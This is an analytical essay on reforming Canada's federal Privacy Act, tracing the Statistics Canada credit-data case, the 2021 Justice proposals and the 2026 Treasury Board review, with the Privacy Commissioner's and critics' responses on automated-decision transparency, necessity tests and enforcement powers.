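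Even a well-drafted test might not have applied to Statistics Canada, because Justice's proposal exempted collections that another Act expressly authorises. The agency could have argued that the Statistics Act authorised its collections in this way. The OPC did not object to the exemption in 2021, although in 2019 it had asked Parliament to reform both the Privacy Act and the Statistics Act.

Statistics Canada voluntarily put both projects on hold, accepted all the recommendations and agreed to build necessity and proportionality into its methods. *Credit reporting agency is authorized to rely on exemption to consent* (2019), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's companion finding under PIPEDA, concluded that TransUnion could disclose the credit data without consent. So neither federal privacy law had prevented the transfer of 24 million people's credit histories.

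### Notice to individuals

The Privacy Act requires an institution to tell people why it is collecting information from them, but the institution has no such duty when it gets the information from someone else. TransUnion added a note to the credit file of each person whose data it had sent to Statistics Canada. People had to request their own file to see the note, and by then Statistics Canada already had the data.

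Justice proposed a general right to notice, with exceptions where:

- the person has already received notice;
- the institution has authority to collect from another source;
- the purpose relates to law enforcement or national security; or
- notice would be practically impossible, would defeat or prejudice the purpose, or would make the information inaccurate.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked the Department of Justice to drop the exceptions to notice for information collected from other sources and for law enforcement and national security. The exception for other sources would have removed most of the new right to notice, because people most need notice when an institution gets their information from someone else. The police would not need a blanket exception, since they could still withhold notice whenever it would prejudice an investigation.

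The OPC also wanted each notice to state what information the institution had collected, when and in what context, and the purposes for which it might use or disclose that information. This wording would allow notice after collection, even though the OPC had criticised Statistics Canada for not informing people in advance. An agency collecting data on 24 million people might also claim the exception for cases where individual notice was practically impossible. The OPC did not set a limit on that exception or discuss the cost of mass notices.

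For indirect collection, Justice preferred a searchable online registry. Institutions would publish there the kinds of information they collect, their legal authority, how they use the information and with whom they share it, along with summaries of privacy impact assessments. This would improve on the existing indexes, which date from the time of paper files, but a registry describes programmes and does not identify the people in them. A reader could have learned from an entry on the credit project that Statistics Canada obtains mortgage balances from TransUnion, but not whether she was one of the 24 million, which balance the agency held or when it had received it. She would also have had to know that the registry existed and which entry to look for.

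To find out more, she would have to file an access request, which is difficult if she does not know that an institution has her data. The OPC therefore suggested that the government explore more direct ways for people to see what departments have collected about them, but it did not propose a specific system.

### Orders and access to the courts

Justice proposed letting the Commissioner issue binding orders, but only over refusals to give people access to their own information. The Information Commissioner, who oversees requests for government records, already had similar powers. An institution would have 30 days to challenge an order in the Federal Court, after which it would have to comply. Justice pointed out that about 85% of the OPC's complaint investigations in the previous fiscal year concerned access, so the new power would cover most complaints.

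The OPC compared types of complaints by the number of people affected rather than the number of complaints. It wrote that access complaints affect "only a few hundred Canadians each year", while investigations into collection, use and disclosure can affect millions. In the credit project, for example, 103 complaints concerned records on 24 million people. Many disclosure complaints probably concern a single file, but one large case can affect more people than years of access complaints.

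The OPC therefore asked for orders to cover collection, use and disclosure as well. Its 2021 news release, *Commissioner encouraged by proposals to modernize the public sector Privacy Act*, went slightly further and referred to all violations of the Act. The OPC noted that regulators in the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand could issue orders to public bodies, as could those in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. Most respondents to the consultation supported stronger powers. The Canadian Bar Association supported only the limited version, and wanted the OPC to separate its investigators from anyone who would decide cases.

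Under Justice's plan, the Commissioner could have negotiated a binding compliance agreement to address improper collection, and the Federal Court could have heard unresolved disputes about collection, use, disclosure, retention and safeguarding. If the Commissioner can issue an order, the institution must obey it or challenge it in court. Otherwise, the Commissioner or the complainant has to go to court, and the institution can continue the practice in the meantime. Wider order-making powers alone would not have stopped the credit project, because the OPC had found it lawful. Parliament would also have had to change the collection test.

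The OPC also objected to allowing court access only for unresolved matters. Justice planned to let the Commissioner decline complaints, and the OPC wanted people to have access to court in those cases too. It recommended the model in section 77 of the Official Languages Act, under which a complainant can apply to the Federal Court after receiving the results of an investigation, after the Commissioner refuses or ends one, or after six months without a result. The Canadian Bar Association and several other respondents supported a private right of action, which would let individuals take a case to court themselves.

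## The 2026 review and the Commissioner's reply

The Department of Justice reported on its consultation in the Government of Canada's *Ce que nous avons entendu* (2021), but the government did not follow it with a bill to reform the Privacy Act. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) made the next attempt when its minister, Shafqat Ali, opened a review on April 2, 2026. According to TBS's *Government of Canada launches review of the Privacy Act* (2026), it would take comments until July 10 and publish a report in the winter of 2026–27.

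The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's policy paper *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) sets out 23 proposals. The first would let institutions share and reuse personal information without consent when this clearly serves a public interest or directly benefits the person. Several others respond to requests the Office of the Privacy Commissioner made in 2021. All 23 describe policy, with draft wording only for some definitions, so their effect depends heavily on how the government turns them into law.

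The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) replied on August 5. It supported most of the package and directed most of its criticism at two proposals, one on enforcement and one that would move requests for personal information into another statute.

### Explanation and human review

Under Proposal 5, an institution would have to explain, on request, how an automated decision system supported a decision and what personal information it used. People could also ask for a human review if they believed the system had made a mistake or used incorrect or incomplete information. These duties would apply to every institution under the Privacy Act, including those outside the Directive.

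TBS also supplied a definition of automated decision-making, which the OPC had requested in 2021 but had not drafted. Like the definition in the Directive, it covers systems that only assist an officer and systems built on fixed rules.

TBS did not set a standard for the explanation. Maya Tremblay, the invented claimant whose housing benefit stopped because a department counted one move twice, could ask what information the system had used. TBS wants people to be able to check the data for errors, which she could do only if the department listed both address entries. The proposal does not prevent the department from answering just "address history".

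The OPC called the transparency requirements a positive step and said people need to know about these systems to use their rights to access, correction and review. The main text of its submission does not repeat the 2021 standard for explanations or the duty to log the information behind a decision. TBS did not propose a logging duty either. Its Proposal 11 would require institutions to dispose of information they no longer need, which raises the same retention problem for logs as Justice's earlier plan.

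In *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (2026), Ignacio Cofone, now at Oxford, argued that the right to an explanation applied too late in the process. He argued that when an officer almost always accepts a system's risk score, the score is the real decision. He cited the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, in which the European Union's top court treated a credit score as an automated decision because the score played a determining role in the outcome. He and TBS may be closer than he suggests, since TBS's example of covered systems includes those that make a prediction or recommendation.

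His objection to the review right is stronger. TBS describes it mainly as a way to catch bad data, which would be enough for Tremblay. But suppose another claimant, whose records are all correct, loses her benefit because she shares a bank account with her sister. If she objected, the department could reply that the system had made no mistake. Cofone would also have the reviewer consider whether the system had treated her fairly, and refer errors that recur within a protected group to the institution's privacy officer.

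The Canadian Bar Association's *Bringing the Privacy Act into the digital age* (2026) warned that reviewers tend to accept a computer's answer as correct, and that systems trained mostly on English data may be biased when they process information in French. FIPA's *Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) raised the same concern about reviewers and proposed that people be able to withdraw consent before a system processes their information. This proposal would be difficult to fit into a law under which institutions mostly act on legal authority instead of consent, and departments would need to keep a manual process for everyone who opted out.

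### Notice

Proposal 6 would require an institution to tell people that an automated system is helping to decide their case and to explain generally how the system works. The institution could do this before the system starts using their information or "as soon as reasonably possible" afterwards. Tremblay might therefore first learn of the scoring system from the letter suspending her payments.

Cofone would require advance notice for decisions on benefits, immigration status and legal rights, unless this was impracticable. He also wanted the Act to require that the notice state the categories of information, the degree of automation, the main factors in the outcome, and the rights to explanation and review. He noted that French law goes further by entitling people, on request, to the parameters an algorithm applied and their weights, subject to secrecy exceptions. Under a rule like that,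 Tremblay would learn that each change of address had added 12 points.

For information shared between institutions, TBS would rely on privacy notices in a central online registry. The OPC supported the registry but wanted the Act to provide for direct notice as well. Notices would state what information the institution had collected, when and from what source, what it would use the information for, and whether other institutions might receive it. The Canadian Bar Association asked for an electronic notice to each person whenever one institution shares their information with another.

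### A necessity test without proportionality

Proposal 10 would replace section 4's test of a direct link to a programme with four conditions:

1. **Legal authority:** the institution has authority for the programme or activity.
2. **Necessity:** it collects only what is "reasonably required" for a clearly defined purpose directly related to the programme.
3. **Effectiveness:** the information is likely to achieve that purpose.
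4. **Minimal intrusiveness:** no less intrusive method could reasonably achieve it.

This is stricter than the 2021 version, even though the second condition keeps the words "reasonably required". Justice had listed factors for an institution to consider, whereas TBS would require it to meet all four conditions. TBS also omitted the reference to "comparable cost" that the OPC had found inappropriate, although an institution could still argue that a much more expensive method would not "reasonably" achieve its purpose. TBS did not keep the express exemption for collections that another Act authorises.

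None of the conditions requires the purpose to be worth the intrusion. For example, if the OPC had been wrong about the less intrusive options in Statistics Canada's banking project, the agency could have met all four conditions and still collected a record of every purchase the sampled households made.

TBS lists proportionality in Proposal 13, among the principles it is considering for the Act. The OPC asked for an explicit proportionality requirement in the collection test itself. It said that the four criteria "typically inform" an assessment of necessity and proportionality, and that an explicit requirement would make this clearer.

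FIPA supported the same change and cited the OPC's 2022 investigation of the coffee chain Tim Hortons, whose app had continuously tracked customers' locations. The OPC found that the company was not using the data for its stated purposes and that the tracking was out of proportion to any benefit. Because the app failed on both counts, the case shows that the two questions differ, but not that a necessity test would have allowed the tracking. FIPA would also apply the full test to an institution's decision whether to use an automated system.

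Proposal 14 would extend the test to inferences. It defines the "creation" of personal data to include assigning derived or inferred information to an identifiable person, and counts creation as collection. The department would have to show that it needed to produce Tremblay's risk score, even if it already held every fact the score was based on. Cofone wanted the Act to include this expressly. He would also require an institution to test whether a system's error rates differ between demographic groups before claiming that the system is effective.

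A related dispute is over which information should count as sensitive. TBS would give the strongest safeguards to listed categories such as health, religion and political opinions. But a system can infer someone's religion from where they go each week. The inference would presumably count as sensitive once the institution had made it, but the location records would not. Cofone would protect the records too if the system was reasonably likely to produce sensitive results. FIPA wanted predictions about people to count as sensitive in general.

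### Impact assessments

Government policy already requires a privacy impact assessment when a programme uses personal information to make decisions about people. Proposal 3 would put that duty into the Act. Institutions would have to complete an assessment before starting such a programme or substantially changing it, and send it to the Commissioner. TBS is also considering requiring them to publish a plain-language summary. Policy would still determine what an assessment must contain, so TBS could reduce it to a short form without Parliament's approval. Scassa and FIPA both wanted the Act to specify at least the minimum contents.

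The OPC asked for mandatory assessments in high-risk circumstances, including:

- high-impact AI systems;
- the development or training of AI models using personal information;
- activities involving sensitive information; and
- processing or storage outside Canada.

Training a model on old case files does not in itself decide anyone's case, so a department might do it without triggering the TBS requirement. In 2021 Justice hoped to cover AI development by widening the term "administrative purpose", but TBS did not revive that idea. The OPC's request would fill the gap. However, the OPC did not define "high-impact" or say whether its list would add to TBS's trigger or replace it. Replacing the trigger could exempt many routine decisions that TBS would cover.

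Cofone proposed a broader trigger, covering any AI system that processes personal information at scale or could affect groups of people differently. His main example was Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records and sent incorrect debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, leading to a settlement of about A$1.8 billion. He argued that Proposal 3 would not have covered it because the scheme never made a decision about one person at a single moment. This is doubtful, since a debt notice is a decision about the person who receives it. His example of facial recognition at an airport is more persuasive because the system scans every traveller before it flags anyone.

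### Corrective action plans

TBS's Proposal 19 would give the Commissioner narrow powers, though its title refers to "binding order-making powers". After finding a breach, the Commissioner could require the institution to write and publish a corrective action plan, and possibly a progress report later. If the institution failed to comply, the Commissioner could take the matter to the Federal Court. The institution could also ask the court to review a disagreement.

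The OPC objected that the Commissioner could not require the plan to contain any particular measure or deadline, so the institution that had broken the law would choose the remedy. The OPC said this risked replacing "one non-binding mechanism with another".

Suppose the Commissioner found that Tremblay's department was routinely counting moves twice. The Commissioner might want it to stop automatic suspensions that week and recheck past cases. The department could instead publish a plan to review its data quality over 18 months and continue the suspensions in the meantime. If it kept to that timetable, the Commissioner would have little basis for going to court under this proposal.

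The OPC asked for the power to order compliance with the Act, as a last resort after an investigation and attempts to settle the complaint informally. If TBS keeps the plans, the OPC wants the Act to define the Commissioner's role in approving, amending and enforcing them, with binding timelines. Cofone would let the Commissioner order an institution to change, suspend or stop an AI system immediately in urgent or systemic cases. He also proposed fines, arguing that bad publicity has less effect on departments than on companies. But a fine on a department is public money paid back to the government, and it would affect the department mainly if it came out of a budget managers wanted to protect.

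FIPA supported Proposal 19, arguing that the Privacy Commissioner's powers should match those of the Information Commissioner, who can issue binding orders on access to records. The proposal would not give the Privacy Commissioner equivalent powers over improper collection, use or disclosure.

Proposal 22 could partly compensate by allowing individuals and the Commissioner to seek Federal Court remedies for a broader range of violations, although suing to restore a housing benefit is slow and expensive. The OPC supported the proposal and wanted court access for all complaints, with damages where appropriate.

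### Moving access requests to another Act

Canadians currently request their own information under the Privacy Act and general government records under the Access to Information Act. TBS called this arrangement confusing, and in Proposal 15 suggested moving requests for personal information into the Access to Information Act. The Information Commissioner's existing order-making powers would then apply to those requests.

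The OPC replied that the move would create the problem it was supposed to solve, because a person would use one law and regulator to obtain their information and another to deal with its misuse. People also need access before they can exercise most other privacy rights, because they cannot challenge information they have not seen. The OPC suggested keeping access in the Privacy Act and having the two commissioners and TBS sign an agreement to redirect complaints and coordinate their procedures.

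Caroline Maynard, the Information Commissioner of Canada, gave the merger conditional support in her *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026). She said a unified system could reduce duplication if it had enough resources and did not weaken existing rights. But she could not tell whether a request for an explanation of an automated decision would fall under the Access to Information Act, the Privacy Act or neither. She also asked which commissioner would handle complaints about corrections.

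TBS has not described the process from a claimant's side. If it adopted the proposals as written, the likely steps, by inference, would be these:

1. Tremblay receives notice of the scoring system and asks for an explanation under the Privacy Act.
2. If the explanation mentions only her "address history", she requests the records under the Access to Information Act. If the department refuses, she complains to the Information Commissioner.
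3. Once she finds the duplicate entry, she returns to the Privacy Act to request a correction and a human review. Any complaint at this stage would probably go to the Privacy Commissioner, because TBS mentions correction complaints in its proposal on that office's powers.

A full explanation at the first step would let her skip the second, which could involve a long wait. *A Skewed “Modernization”* (2026), a policy paper on the two access systems, reports that the Information Commissioner received 3,626 complaints in 2025 and had 119 staff, while the OPC accepted 1,725 complaints and had 229 staff. More than 10% of the Information Commissioner's complaints dated from before 2024. The OPC's total included 1,279 complaints under the Privacy Act. If about 85% of those concerned access, the share Justice gave in 2021, moving them to the Information Commissioner would increase that office's caseload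 by roughly 30%.

Neither Act sets a deadline for investigations, so Tremblay could also face a long wait under the present system. The move would give her one advantage, since the Information Commissioner could order the department to release her records. Parliament could give her the same advantage by granting the Privacy Commissioner that power.

Some information might be unavailable under either Act. TBS would exclude de-identified information from access requests and limit access to recorded information. One of its examples of unrecorded information is a face scan that checks whether an online user is a real person without saving the image. Someone the scan wrongly rejected would have no record to request. Maynard asked how people in this position could seek a correction or review. If institutions could refuse access to de-identified information at all, the OPC would require them to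 show that they could not reasonably re-identify the person's data.

### The 2021 requests in 2026

The table lists the OPC's main requests from 2021, including Justice proposals that it endorsed. Numbers in brackets refer to TBS proposals.

| OPC position in 2021 | TBS in 2026 | OPC in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define automated decision-making | Definition covers systems that assist or replace human judgment (14) | No comment in the main text |
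| Right to a meaningful explanation, with a set standard | Explanation on request, with no detailed standard (5) | Welcomes the transparency rules; main text does not repeat the standard |
| Minimum explanation where secrecy prevents a full one | No equivalent | Not repeated in the main text |
| Right to human intervention | Human review on request (5) | Welcomes the wider transparency package |
| Duty to log and trace information | No equivalent | Not repeated in the main text |
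| Treat inferences as collection | Included (14) | No comment in the main text |
| Privacy impact assessments in law | Required for programmes that make decisions about people (3) | Agrees; wants high-impact AI and model training covered |
| Proportionality requirement for collection | Missing from the four-part test (10); possible principle (13) | Asks for it explicitly |
| Fuller notice to individuals | Plain-language notices, a registry and notice of automated systems (4, 6) | Wants required contents and direct notice |
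| Binding orders on collection, use and disclosure | Corrective action plans (19) | Wants orders requiring compliance with the Act |
| Wider access to the Federal Court | Remedies for more types of violation (22) | Supports it for all complaints, with damages where appropriate |

### Objections to the wider reform

Some critics thought the main problem was the data sharing in Proposal 1. In *Treasury Board wants to ‘modernize’ Privacy Act by legalizing more personal data*, Rubin (2026) argued that the reform would turn the Privacy Act into a "data integration act" and give people less say over their information. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association made a similar objection in its *Feedback on the 2026 Review of the Privacy Act*, though it supported making services easier to use. The OPC accepted that reusing a name or address could spare people repeated forms, but it wanted the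 Act to specify which information institutions could share, for what purposes and with whom, and to require the effect on privacy to be proportionate.

More data sharing would also affect automated decisions. Under Proposal 2, programmes would normally have to take common data from designated official sources. If Tremblay's department got her address from one such source, it might never create the duplicate. But if the source was wrong, every system that relied on it could repeat the error. The OPC therefore asked for rules on who is accountable for decisions based on shared data.

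Cofone called for reorganising the whole Act because, he argued, it regulates the collection of information while AI does much of its harm by generating new information. His recommendations were less drastic. He reviewed 11 of the 23 proposals, supported all of them with changes, and mostly added duties to the structure TBS had suggested. His most substantial addition was class actions for people harmed by the same system, who might not be able to detect a pattern of errors from their own cases.

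The law firm Gowling WLG warned in *Canada launches review of the Privacy Act* that mandatory assessments, breach reporting and stronger safeguards could create new obligations for companies that handle personal information for federal institutions. Cofone would also require publication of contractors' design specifications, descriptions of training data, and validation results. Some suppliers would surely resist, claiming these as trade secrets.

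Private companies may also soon have stronger duties to explain and review automated decisions than federal departments have. On June 15, during the consultation, the government introduced Bill C-36, a new privacy law for the private sector. Section 63 covers explanation and human review of automated decisions, according to Gowling WLG. The Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) page showed the bill awaiting second-reading debate that summer. If Parliament passed it before reforming the Privacy Act, customers would have stronger rights than benefit claimants, as they would have had under Bill C-11.
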